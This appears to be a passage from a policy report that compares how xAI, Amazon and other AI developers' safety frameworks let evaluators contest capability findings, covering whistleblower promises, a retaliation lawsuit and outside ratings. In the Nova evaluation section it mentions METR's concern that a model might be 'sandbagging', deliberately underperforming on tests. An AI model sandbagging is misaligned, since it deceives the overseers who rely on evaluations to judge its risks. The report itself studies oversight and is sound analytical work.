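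The governance section now has two sentences. In the first, xAI says it maintains governance structures designed to meet the law and carry out the framework. In the second, it mentions managing risks throughout a model's life and "ongoing legal and compliance reviews". These reviews seem to replace the audits by risk owners, the people xAI makes responsible for particular risks.

The reporting promise may have disappeared partly because xAI reorganised the whole document and dropped the section on public transparency, which contained it. But the whistleblower sentence was in a list of emergency steps, most of which xAI kept almost word for word. xAI cut the step containing that sentence and added one about giving incident reports to the authorities when the law requires it. It also removed "safety culture" from the step on reviewing an incident afterwards, where it had been an example of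 what might need to change. These edits look deliberate, but they do not show whether xAI closed its reporting channel.

The June text does mention "(anonymous) reporting channels", but as a possible way to monitor a model after release, alongside user feedback and incident forms. The wording closely follows a list of monitoring methods in the EU Code. The channels are probably meant for users and other outsiders, though an employee might be able to use one open to everyone.

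### Which text applies in California

The June framework appears to be xAI's latest, but xAI does not state in the text whether it replaces the December version. The shared title and xAI's statement that the newer one represents its "current understanding and approach" suggest that it does.

The content of the two texts, however, suggests that xAI may have written the June one for the EU and kept the December one for California. In December, xAI declared that the framework complied with SB 53, and it copied the act's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote. The June text does not mention the act or use the term "catastrophic risk". It refers to "systemic risk", cites the EU Code and covers the four risks the Code singles out. One of these, harmful manipulation, was not a separate category in the December version. The June text also took effect about a month before the EU's AI Office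 gained its enforcement powers.

SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. If the June text replaced the December one, and if removing a protection for staff is a material change, xAI had to publish a justification by about the end of July. xAI gives none in the June text, writing only that it may change its approach as it gains experience. It may have published one separately or concluded that it did not need to.

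Employees in California kept their legal protection when xAI removed the promise, because SB 53 and the state's general whistleblower law still apply. The December promise went further in one respect by covering every xAI employee, wherever they worked and whatever their job.

The promise may also have given California's Attorney General a way to seek a civil penalty for retaliation. SB 53's civil penalty applies when a developer breaks its own framework, but not when it retaliates. If xAI had punished someone for an anonymous report while the December text was in force, the Attorney General could have argued that the company had broken its framework. The Attorney General can't make that argument under the June text.

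The removal is also surprising because xAI wrote the 2026 text with the EU Code in mind. xAI adopted much of the Code's procedure for assessing risk, but none of its examples of a healthy risk culture, which include reporting channels that staff use. Those examples are optional, so omitting them does not by itself breach the Code.

### Following a determination through the June text

xAI commits to a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It may also run smaller evaluations when, for example, it releases an updated model or learns of a serious incident, but it does not promise to. In a full assessment, it first identifies the ways in which a model could cause severe harm. Then it gathers evidence, which may include benchmarks, attacks by testers and "human uplift studies", and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

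xAI then applies acceptance criteria to each risk and to the overall risk, with a "margin of security", and will release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It may also limit who can use the model or run the whole assessment again. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were.

xAI does not specify whose judgment this is. The subject of nearly every sentence is "xAI" or "we", and the text does not mention a committee, an executive or a council. Microsoft at least refers to its Executive Officers, and Meta identifies two officials by title. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists xAI among five companies whose updated frameworks sometimes lack "clear decision authority". The problem is not new, because xAI's earlier versions did not identify a decision-maker either.

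Without a published decision-maker for xAI's releases, nobody outside the company can check whether an objection reached the right person, and a manager who received one could plausibly say that the decision belonged to someone else. Employees may still know who approves releases, and in a small company an evaluator might be able to object to that person directly.

A risk owner is the most obvious person for staff to approach with a concern. Under the February 2025 draft, an evaluator concerned about a biological result could have gone to the risk owner for weapons of mass destruction. The later versions do not say how xAI divides risks among the owners. They make risk owners responsible for mitigating risks and watching for incidents, but do not say whether a risk owner can stop a release or must pass on a colleague's objection.

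"Employee escalation" would probably not help with staff objections before a model's release. The term appears in the section on incident reporting, where xAI describes how it detects and investigates incidents and threats. An engineer who saw a user getting dangerous help from Grok could presumably escalate it, but a dispute about how to read a study of an unreleased model is not an incident. The text also does not specify who receives an escalation or whether they must reply.

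xAI also promises to document the results of its assessments, but not the disagreements behind them.

### The uplift study under both texts

The December framework did not specify how the 21-point gap in the invented uplift study should affect the release decision. For biology and chemistry, xAI required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries in an internal test developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. That test measures how often the safeguards fail, whereas the uplift study measures how much the model helps someone who gets an answer.

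Suppose the model answers 8 of 200 restricted queries, or 4%. The committee can say that the model meets the criterion and the 21-point gap is irrelevant to it. The lead might reply that the sample is too small, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 8% and the true rate could easily be above the limit. Or the lead might argue that answering even one query in 25 is too many if each answer helps a novice this much. These objections are reasonable, but neither is a report of "nonadherence", so the December promise would not clearly have covered them.

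The promise would have covered a clearer case, in which the model answered 12 of the 200 queries, or 6%, and xAI released it anyway. The lead could then have reported a breach anonymously. xAI might have cited a passage that allows a release if its benefits outweigh the risk shown by a particular benchmark. But the passage's example was a model with cyber capabilities that xAI might give to trusted parties, which is very different from a general release of a model that helps with biology.

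xAI has reportedly broken its framework before. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that the company's own documents showed that Grok Code Fast 1, released soon after the August 2025 framework, violated its terms. An employee who noticed such a violation is the person the promise was written for, although in August xAI was still using the future tense.

The June framework covers the lead's study more clearly, since it lists uplift studies among its possible evaluations. But xAI removed the 1-in-20 limit and now refers to "risk tiers" without describing them, so the lead has no published threshold to cite, despite believing that the result crosses one. The lead's best remaining argument is probably the promised margin of security. Because the study's confidence interval is so wide, the lead could say that a cautious company should plan for a figure well above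 21. The committee could reply that its criteria already include a margin, and an outsider could not check whether they do.

Vaguer criteria leave more room for professional disagreement and make a breach harder to prove. An employee who saw xAI release a model above the old limit could cite a specific number in a report. Under the June text, the same employee would have to argue that the company's overall judgment was unreasonable.

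The answer to all five questions is no under both texts. Staff could have used the December channel to report to someone other than the people who made a decision, but only if they alleged a breach. By June, xAI had also dropped its published protection against retaliation, which any objection procedure depends on.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, a former xAI manager, alleges that weeks after publishing the August 2025 promise, the company dismissed him for raising safety concerns. Kim was an early employee who joined in 2024 and moved into a leadership position within months. In June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026) reported that he filed the suit in Santa Clara County and that his warnings concerned discrimination, misinformation and the use of Grok to develop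 dangerous weapons.

Kim says he repeatedly complained to his supervisors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that xAI's founder, Elon Musk, expected the company to carry out appropriate safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, disregarded Musk's instructions and rejected Kim's proposals for safeguards. Kim says Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leadership.

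These are allegations by one side in a lawsuit, and Kim now leads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that focuses on the risks of AI. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters. The company's fullest public response came at a New York City Council hearing on AI safety on 16 October 2026. Its senior manager of global government affairs, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, testified under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and his allegations, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. It is therefore unclear whether the company disputes his account. Press coverage of the hearing mentions no ruling in the case.

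Kim also testified that only three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training while he was there. If that is right, an evaluator with a disputed study would have had very few qualified colleagues to ask for a second opinion, though the number may have changed since he left. Kang (2026) reported in *xAI Safety* that Kim testified his boss had called AI safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway.

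In his complaint, as quoted by Reuters, Kim says that xAI's failure to prioritise safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". Much of what he describes sounds like a professional disagreement about how much testing and protection Grok needed. But SB 53 was not yet in force when he lost his job, and California's general whistleblower law protects reports of lawbreaking, so he had good reason to connect his criticism of xAI's judgement to illegal conduct.

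The anonymous channel xAI had promised in August would probably not have helped him much, even if it already existed. It was for reporting breaches of the framework, while his complaint, as reported, was that the company gave safety too little priority. He had also made the complaint openly and often, so colleagues would have recognised it even if he had submitted it anonymously.

If his account is accurate, his main difficulty was getting his concerns past his supervisor. He was dismissed before he could give the presentation, which would have put them before more senior people. If a rule had required xAI to send a manager's written objection to its leadership, his argument could have reached them without him. If xAI dismissed him for unrelated reasons, the case is much weaker evidence of how it handles objections.

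The hearing did little to clarify what protection staff have now. Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the council's technology committee, said AI companies had been unable to answer basic questions about whistleblower protections, among other subjects, according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions,’ De La Rosa on SpaceXAI* (2026). The council is considering a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. The bill would not reward an evaluator who objects that 21 points of uplift is too much, because the evaluator would have no violation to report.

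## Amazon's one-way escalation of evaluation results

Amazon's evaluators must report to senior executives when a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold. The company has published no similar reporting rule for an evaluator who thinks colleagues have wrongly placed a model below the threshold. Under Amazon's framework, a missed danger therefore gets less scrutiny than a false alarm, though it is usually the worse mistake.

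### A framework from February 2025

Amazon released its Frontier Model Safety Framework for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The other four companies have all revised theirs in 2026, but no newer version of Amazon's appears to be public. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) still cited the 2025 text in January. Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year but to update it only "as necessary", so it may have reviewed the text and left it unchanged.

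ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) explains that SB 53 requires large developers to update their frameworks annually, so Amazon has to do more if the law covers it. Amazon does not appear to have published a separate document for California, and it may have concluded that the law does not apply to it. It has also signed the EU Code, so the AI Office may have a newer, unpublished document.

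An Amazon spokesperson said in September that companies should release models when they are "ready and safe", according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). The 2025 framework is still the best public guide to who at Amazon decides when a model meets that standard.

### How a finding reaches the executives

Amazon sets one Critical Capability Threshold in each of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and automated AI research. Its framework has no lower tier like Google DeepMind's or scale like Microsoft's, so a model has either reached a threshold or not.

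Evaluators first use benchmarks, expert attacks and uplift studies to find the most a model can do. Amazon calls these tests maximal capability evaluations and says one is usually not enough for an informed determination. Evaluators later run a safeguards evaluation to check whether the protections work.

When an evaluation exceeds a threshold, the team that ran it must report this to the senior vice president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. The senior vice president is probably Peter DeSantis, whom *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) identifies as head of the artificial general intelligence unit at Amazon's cloud business.

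| Finding | Report to senior leadership | What happens before release |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | Required from the evaluation team | Leadership approves the safeguards and makes a go/no-go decision |
| Below the threshold | Not required | Unspecified people review the results during the launch process |

The reporting duty is a good but limited rule. It falls on the people who ran the evaluations, and two of the three recipients, the security chief and a lawyer, do not run model development. An executive in a hurry to launch would know that those two had the same report. Amazon does not explain what happens if the three disagree, and none of their titles suggests training in biology.

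The go/no-go decision may also apply to models below the threshold. Amazon requires a safeguards evaluation for every frontier model and says that senior leadership will review the safeguards report before deciding. But the sentence about leadership's review comes at the end of a paragraph about models above the threshold. Even if the decision does cover models below it, the executives would learn how well the filters work, which is not what the evaluation lead in the invented case is arguing about.

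### The uplift study at Amazon

The committee would have an easier case at Amazon than at most of the other companies. A model reaches Amazon's weapons threshold if it provides "material uplift" that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon.

If making a weapon took five stages like the one in the lead's study, and a novice had an independent 62% chance of success at each stage with the model and 41% without it, the novice would finish all five about 9% of the time with the model and about 1% without it. The lead could call that eightfold increase material, while the committee could answer that a novice who fails nine times out of ten is not reliable. Amazon's definition supports both arguments, but the committee probably has the better reading because the definition requires reliability as well as uplift.

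Amazon counts only uplift beyond publicly available research and "existing tools, such as internet search". A rival's chatbot is arguably an existing tool. If so, the lead should have given the control group access to it.

The framework is less clear about who decides whether the study exceeds the threshold. It mentions no committee between the evaluators and the executives, so the lead could argue that the team that ran the study also judges it, and send the report. All three executives would then see the 21-point gap, which is a better outcome for the lead than the other frameworks offer. The committee could reply that one study rarely settles the question, and that the team has nothing to report until the company has weighed all the evidence. Amazon's wording allows either view, so a lead who sent the report against the committee's wishes would take a risk.

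If the committee's view prevails, the duty to report helps only a lead who thinks the committee was too cautious. A finding that the model is above the threshold goes to senior leadership automatically, and the executives might well ask the lead, who ran the study, about it and correct a false alarm. A lead who thinks the committee was not cautious enough gets no such hearing, because a finding below the threshold does not have to go to the executives, who may not hear about a missed danger until after release.

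Two other checks might catch the dispute. Whoever reviews the results during the launch process could notice the gap and ask about it. Amazon also requires all software and AI projects to pass "a full security and safety review" by a central security team, which does not build the model and can apparently stop a launch. But Amazon describes this review in an appendix on its existing security practices, and a security team may have no reason to reopen a finding about biology.

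Amazon has a sensible reason not to send every negative result to its executives. Most models will be far below most thresholds, and executives who receive dozens of routine reports will stop reading them carefully. A narrower rule would avoid this by requiring the evaluation team to report a negative result only if one of its members had signed an objection to it. Amazon already has two-person rules for all code that its engineers check in, so it is used to getting a second opinion before a mistake can spread.

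### "When in doubt, escalate"

In the same appendix, Amazon writes that training, mentoring and the principles "see something, say something", "when in doubt, escalate" and "no blame" reinforce its security culture. "When in doubt, escalate" is the phrase in the framework that best fits the lead's situation. An evaluator who is 65% sure that a model has crossed a threshold is in doubt, and could escalate under such a rule without accusing anyone. "No blame" is the closest the framework comes to protecting staff from retaliation.

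The appendix, however, summarises security controls that protect Amazon's systems and data, and the next item on its list is monitoring staff for insider threats. An engineer who spots a suspicious login is clearly supposed to escalate it, but the framework's main text does not extend the principle to capability findings. Amazon could extend it with one sentence. A lead could still quote the phrase to a manager, and a reasonable manager might accept it.

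Amazon's leadership principles, which it publishes for its whole workforce, deal with disagreement more directly. Under one of them, "Have Backbone; Disagree and Commit", people should challenge decisions they disagree with, even when this is uncomfortable, and then commit fully once the company has decided. Amazon opens the framework by saying it looks to these principles every day, but the one it cites is "Success and Scale Bring Broad Responsibility".

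The principle is most useful to the lead before the committee decides. It makes speaking up part of the job, which is stronger than Microsoft's encouragement to report concerns, and a manager who punished the lead for arguing would be violating the company's stated culture. After the decision, the principle works against the lead, because an Amazon employee who kept contesting a settled position could seem to have failed to commit, unlike staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The principle also doesn't require a record of the objection, so once the lead commits, the file may show only agreement.

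The lead could put a dissent on file and still commit to the launch and work hard on it. There is a good argument for committing, because a company whose staff reopened every decision would get little done, and people who lost an argument can still help carry out the plan well.

Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to an OECD questionnaire, also mentions no channel for staff to contest a finding. It describes a central Responsible AI Governance team, which the lead could presumably write to, and procedures for triaging and escalating reported incidents. The governance questions did not ask how staff contest a finding, so the omission is weak evidence that Amazon has no such channel.

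For Amazon's 2025 text, the answer to all five questions is no. It comes closest to a yes on the first question because it requires results above the threshold to be reported to senior leadership, but that report doesn't cover disagreements about results below the threshold.

### Borderline findings in the Nova evaluations

Amazon has published evaluations of two Nova models that contain results an evaluator might dispute. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, asked the model 120 biology questions. Nova Premier answered 78 directly, including 44 that experts had marked as ones it definitely should not answer. The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient"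 to cross the biological threshold.

This finding was below the threshold, so the framework did not require anyone to report it to senior leadership. The executives may have seen it anyway. But a biologist at Amazon who thought the answers were already complete enough to be dangerous would have had no specified way to tell the executives.

The January 2026 paper reports a result even closer to the invented dispute. Nemesys ran an uplift study of Nova 2.0 Lite with nearly 800 participants and placed the model below the "overall" weapons threshold, but found a "meaningful" uplift for radiological weapons because the model's help improved the scientific and technical parts of attack planning. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for those topics.

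An evaluator could have argued that this result crossed the threshold, because a model can meet Amazon's definition through any one of the four kinds of weapon. Krishna and colleagues report that the study found the model below the risk threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which leaves its radiological status less clear. Amazon's best answer is probably that better planning falls well short of reliably building and using a device. Somebody still had to decide that "meaningful" uplift was not the "material" uplift in the definition, and the paper does not identify that person.

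To Amazon's credit, it added safeguards that its framework did not require, which is roughly what the lead wants. But because the model was officially below the threshold, senior leadership did not have to approve those safeguards. Krishna and colleagues do not report repeating the radiological tests with the stronger filters.

Nova Premier's cyber tests were open to a different objection. In one hacking challenge, content filters stopped the model before it produced a working attack, which Krishna and colleagues treat as a limit on its potential for practical exploitation. But a maximal capability evaluation is supposed to find the most a model can do, and an attacker might get around the filters. METR raised a similar point about some of the AI research tests. It agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but recommended repeating certain probes with the safeguards off to rule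 out "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance.

Amazon published METR's reservation, but neither paper mentions one from Amazon's own evaluators, who may have had none. Internal dissent would have been most useful on cybersecurity, where Amazon's own teams did the hands-on testing of Nova Premier and neither paper names an outside reviewer.

The papers also show that a summary can make an evaluator's opinion sound broader than it is. The Nova 2.0 Lite paper says in its introduction that external reviewers "concur that the model is safe for public release". METR's statement, printed later in the same paper, is narrower. METR believes that the model does not cross the threshold for automated AI research, a view based mainly on results that Amazon supplied. If Amazon started to pass staff objections upward, it would be safer to attach the evaluator's own words than a summary of them.

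### Ergo and releases that Amazon cannot reverse

On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a model for software engineering and other long tasks (Amazon, 2026). Its weights are fully open, so anyone can download it, run it on their own hardware and customise it with their own data.

Releasing a model's weights makes it much harder to fix a mistaken finding that the model is below a threshold. After the radiological result for Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon could strengthen its filters and monitoring because customers reached the model through Amazon's service. People who run Ergo themselves can leave such filters out, and Amazon cannot take back copies already downloaded. The main text of the framework has no separate rule for releasing weights. An evaluator who objects to an open release therefore needs a hearing before launch, because committing to the decision and raising the objection again later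 would achieve very little.

The committee could fairly reply that an open release of Ergo may add almost nothing if Kimi K3.1 Pro, an already available open model, can give an attacker the same help. Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks count only uplift beyond publicly available tools, and Amazon reports that Kimi beats Ergo on several public coding tests. The lead could accept this and still worry that each new open model raises the baseline for the next one. A series of releases could then make weapons much easier to build without any single model providing material uplift.

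Amazon promises to publish information about a frontier model's safety evaluation at launch, in documents such as service cards. It has posted a model card for Ergo on Hugging Face, where developers share models. If an evaluator had disagreed with a finding about Ergo, noting the disagreement on the card would help people who download the model decide which safeguards to add.

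## How outside assessments rate these channels

Outside assessors have rated staff reporting at all five companies, and their results conflict. One group gave xAI 75% for speak-up culture, while another gave its whistleblowing policy 1 out of 10. The scores differ largely because the groups looked at different documents. Neither group asked directly whether an evaluator can contest a determination.

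### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index covers nine developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It leaves out Microsoft and Amazon because the institute focuses on companies with the most capable models.

Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators and graded companies in six areas, including governance and accountability. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy the company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated staff who spoke up. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, so readers can't tell from a governance grade how much whistleblowing counted.

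The institute itself scored the quality of each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five groups. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people at AI companies who want to flag risks, helped with this work. Most of the items come from international standards for whistleblowing systems. An item scores 0 if the institute has no information about it, so the scores partly measure how much a company discloses.

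| Group of items | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Google's overall score is almost the highest of the nine, just below Anthropic's 5.7. A few group scores are about a point lower than the average of their items, but correcting them would not change the order of these three companies.

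### What the companies told the institute

Much of the evidence comes from a Future of Life Institute survey with 16 questions about whistleblowing. The institute published answers from Google DeepMind and xAI in its November 2025 round. In 2026, Google DeepMind replied only that nothing had changed, and Meta answered many of the questions. xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition of the institute's index, so the institute reused xAI's earlier answers.

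One question was how independently the whistleblowing function can investigate. xAI, Google and Meta all chose the strongest option, that it can investigate senior management and bring in outside experts without anyone's approval. The institute cannot verify such answers. Meta's answer fits poorly with its planned protocol, under which every report eventually goes to the two officials who make the determinations. Meta may have been describing its existing whistleblower policy, which it does not publish in full.

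The question about scope is more informative. Google DeepMind and Meta said their policies cover all five kinds of concern on the institute's list:

- violations of the law
- violations of the company's safety framework
- credible safety concerns that "may not violate specific policies"
- pressure to compromise safety standards or suppress concerns
- misleading communications about what AI can do

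xAI selected only violations of the law. Yet its August 2025 framework had promised a way to report breaches of the framework. An employee who relied on that promise in November might have found that the whistleblowing policy did not cover the report. The gap has probably narrowed since January, because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework.

The third item on the list is closest to the evaluation lead's case. At Google DeepMind or Meta, the lead could apparently report the 21-point result as a safety concern without alleging a breach, an option neither company's framework offers. Google DeepMind also said its whistleblowing function has its own AI experts, so the investigator might be able to follow the argument about the confidence interval. But these are survey answers, and staff cannot hold a company to them as they could to a published rule. The lead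 would also have to describe a scientific disagreement as a safety concern.

Google DeepMind also chose the strongest option on deadlines. According to its answer, it acknowledges a report within 7 days, gives an update within 30 and reaches a final outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the reporter may go to senior leadership or a regulator. xAI said it had no specific deadlines.

However, in 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Google 0 out of 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 2 for giving feedback within three months. The institute does not explain why these scores differ so much from the survey answer. Perhaps it found nothing in Google's public documents to support the answer. Even if the answer is accurate, 90 days is too long when a release decision is made as quickly as the one on Gemini 4 Argon.

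### Why Meta rose and xAI fell

In the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta rose from sixth place in winter 2025 to fourth in summer 2026, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The rankings make Meta's improvement look bigger than it was, since its score rose only from 1.10 to 1.32 on a scale where a D is worth 1. xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65, which is a failing grade.

The governance grades go back further, to the summer 2025 edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025):

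| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | D | C- | C- |
| Meta | D- | D | D+ |
| xAI | C- | D | F |

The reviewers credited Meta with more internal and external testing, a framework with strong threat modelling, and more willingness to engage with severe risks after a change of leadership. They were much less impressed by its treatment of critics, objecting among other things that it was "actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement" against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook. She faces a $50,000 fine each time she promotes her memoir or disparages the company. They called this inconsistent with Meta's reasonable scores for its written policy.

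The reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing and no defined decision-maker in its framework. The institute also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI failed the section on current harms after reports that Grok had generated large amounts of child sexual abuse material. None of these criticisms concerns xAI's reporting channel, but its low whistleblowing score presumably contributed to its F for governance.

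The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. xAI therefore got its F while its December framework still promised anonymous reporting. xAI removed that promise at the end of June, which might count against it in the next edition. The institute's record of disputes at xAI also omits the lawsuit Devin Kim filed in June.

The record for Google includes an unfair dismissal claim that a DeepMind AI engineer brought in Britain after protesting against the company's military work for Israel. Google disputes his account. None of the individual disputes that the institute describes at Google, Meta or xAI is about whether a model had reached a capability threshold.

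### Anonymous disclosures to the press

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* collects cases in which insiders spoke anonymously, mostly to journalists. AIWI tracked 30 selected cases between March 2025 and February 2026 and classed 16 of them as AI safety concerns. Seven of the 16 involve OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. None involves Google, Microsoft or Amazon.

AIWI does not explain how it selected the 16 cases, and its definition of a safety concern is loose. One case is about slow progress on OpenAI's Stargate data centres. In the Anthropic case, the sources included Pentagon officials. The collection therefore can't show how often staff at each company leak, or whether Google's employees are happier with their internal channels than xAI's. Journalists may pay more attention to Elon Musk's companies, or Google's staff may be more afraid of getting caught.

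Most of the summaries also omit whether the source tried an internal channel first, though two give more detail. Former employees of X and xAI told the Washington Post that safety teams had "repeatedly warned management" that the companies' AI tools could be used to make child sexual abuse material. At Meta, engineers and researchers reportedly raised concerns about the Llama 4 models, and some left. Meta had submitted a specially optimised version to benchmarks instead of the one it released publicly.

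Like the evaluation lead's case, the Meta case involves technical staff who objected to how their company presented a model's results. But AIWI's summary does not cover whether anyone at Meta recorded or answered the objection.

### Ratings of the framework texts

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies, including the five covered here. The team, from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the governance criteria and two others checked the results. The team credited only what a framework contains, and gave more credit for firm commitments than for phrases like "may consider".

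Two of their criteria bear on staff objections. "Speak-up culture" covers protected ways to report concerns, and "challenge functions" covers people or bodies that can push back on management's decisions. The table sets these scores beside the institute's:

| Company | Speak-up culture (Stelling and colleagues) | Challenge functions (Stelling and colleagues) | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 (Future of Life Institute) |
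|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 10% or lower | 10% or lower | 5.6 |
| Meta | 10% or lower | 25% | 4.7 |
| xAI | 75% | 10% or lower | 1.0 |
| Microsoft | 75% | 10% or lower | Not rated |
| Amazon | 10% or lower | 10% or lower | Not rated |

xAI scored well on speak-up culture because of the reporting promise in its 2025 framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present and not whether it is any good. The institute looked for details of how xAI's policy worked and found few. Google is the reverse case, because its framework omits reporting channels that its code of conduct and survey answers describe.

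Microsoft's scores show most clearly that a company can have a good reporting channel and almost no way to challenge a decision. Even a high score for challenge functions would not mean that an evaluator had the right to object. No company scored above 50% for these functions. NVIDIA scored 50% partly for interviewing its engineering teams about model capabilities and threats, and Meta scored 25% for consulting outside experts "where relevant".

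These ratings apply to the 2025 texts. xAI would probably lose most of its 75% now that it has dropped the promise, while Meta would probably gain something for its planned protocol. Stelling and colleagues had already lowered Google DeepMind's score for advisory bodies after version 3.0 dropped the councils' names. They acknowledge that a company may simplify its public text while improving its internal process, but point out that outsiders can't tell without an explanation.

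The most relevant criticism of a current framework is in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, an AI governance research group. The reviewer liked the new lower tier of thresholds and the stronger security standard, but criticized the governance section for not explaining who is responsible for which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a release, or "what happens when internal teams disagree". Future of Life Institute similarly recommended that Google DeepMind establish clear decision-making authority, and found it unclear which body could halt a deployment without executive leadership.

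A simple count of features misses all of this. METR found some form of "accountability" in all twelve of the frameworks it compared.

### How close the measures come to the five questions

Several of the institute's 29 items resemble parts of the five-question test, but they apply to investigations of complaints, not to disagreements about determinations.

| Question | Closest item in the index | Google | Meta | xAI |
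|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the objection reach someone other than the decision-maker? | Separate channel for reports about executives | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Does the company record it with the determination? | Secure case records with an audit trail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Must a named person answer it? | Status and follow-up within three months | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Can the objector take it higher? | Appeal to an independent body or board committee | 5 | 0 | 0 |

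The item on appeals comes closest. Google scored 5 on it, the only score above zero among the nine companies. But if an investigator found that the committee had followed its rules, the lead could appeal that finding and still never get an answer about the 21 points.

The transparency indicator is the closest measure for the fifth question, on disclosure. The institute gives its highest tier to companies that publish figures such as the number of reports, their topics and the follow-up. It cites Microsoft as an example of a large company open about its whistleblowing system. Such totals would be useful, but a reader could not tell from them whether an evaluator had disputed the release of a particular model.

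The scoring also gives companies little reason to add an appeal. The overall score appears to be a simple average of the five group scores, so a full right of appeal would raise Meta's score by only 0.4, from 4.7 to about 5.1. Meta already gets the same 0.4 for its training programme.

A company could score 10 on every item and still have no rule for recording a professional disagreement alongside the decision it concerns. Conversely, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for differing professional opinions would earn little credit on this scale, because the agency handles misconduct and anonymous allegations separately. The institute could fix this by adding a survey question on whether an evaluator who disputes a capability finding is entitled to a written answer before release.

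## What the absence of a provision does and does not imply

None of the five companies has published a rule that passes the whole test. Of the 25 answers to the five questions, 23 are a plain no, and the other two are Microsoft's.

| Company and text | Reaches someone other than the decision-maker? | On file with the determination? | Named person must answer? | Objector can take it higher? | Disclosed outside? | Retaliation protection in the framework |
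|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | None |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Qualified yes | Partly, at most | No | No | No | Yes, for raising concerns |
| Meta, April 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | Planned, for reports of noncompliance |
| xAI, June 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | None since the 2026 text |
| Amazon, February 2025 | No | No | No | No | No | Only a "no blame" principle for security |

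To infer anything about the companies themselves, an outsider has to guess why the provision is missing. Some possible reasons are much more worrying than others.

### Unpublished procedures

A framework is a summary for outsiders, and no company publishes all its internal rules, so a practice missing from the framework may still exist. Google DeepMind mentions "escalation procedures" without describing them, and Meta does not publish its whistleblower policy in full. An evaluation team could easily make a habit of recording its lead's view in the committee's minutes without anyone thinking that this belonged in a public document. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, omits a way to report safety concerns that involve no policy violation, which the company describes in its survey answers.

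At least one of the five companies probably does have a process for staff objections that its framework leaves out. But lack of space is a poor explanation for the omission, because a sentence on what happens to an evaluator's objection would be short, and the frameworks include much smaller details. Amazon writes that it keeps records of physical access to its data centres for at least ten years. Microsoft specifies that the best models should typically score below 70% on a benchmark before it will use that benchmark for screening.

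A good unpublished procedure is more useful to the evaluation lead in the invented case than a bad published one, but it is much less useful to everybody else. The company can drop it without telling anyone, and outsiders cannot check whether managers followed it last time. A new evaluator may not know it exists.

### General corporate channels

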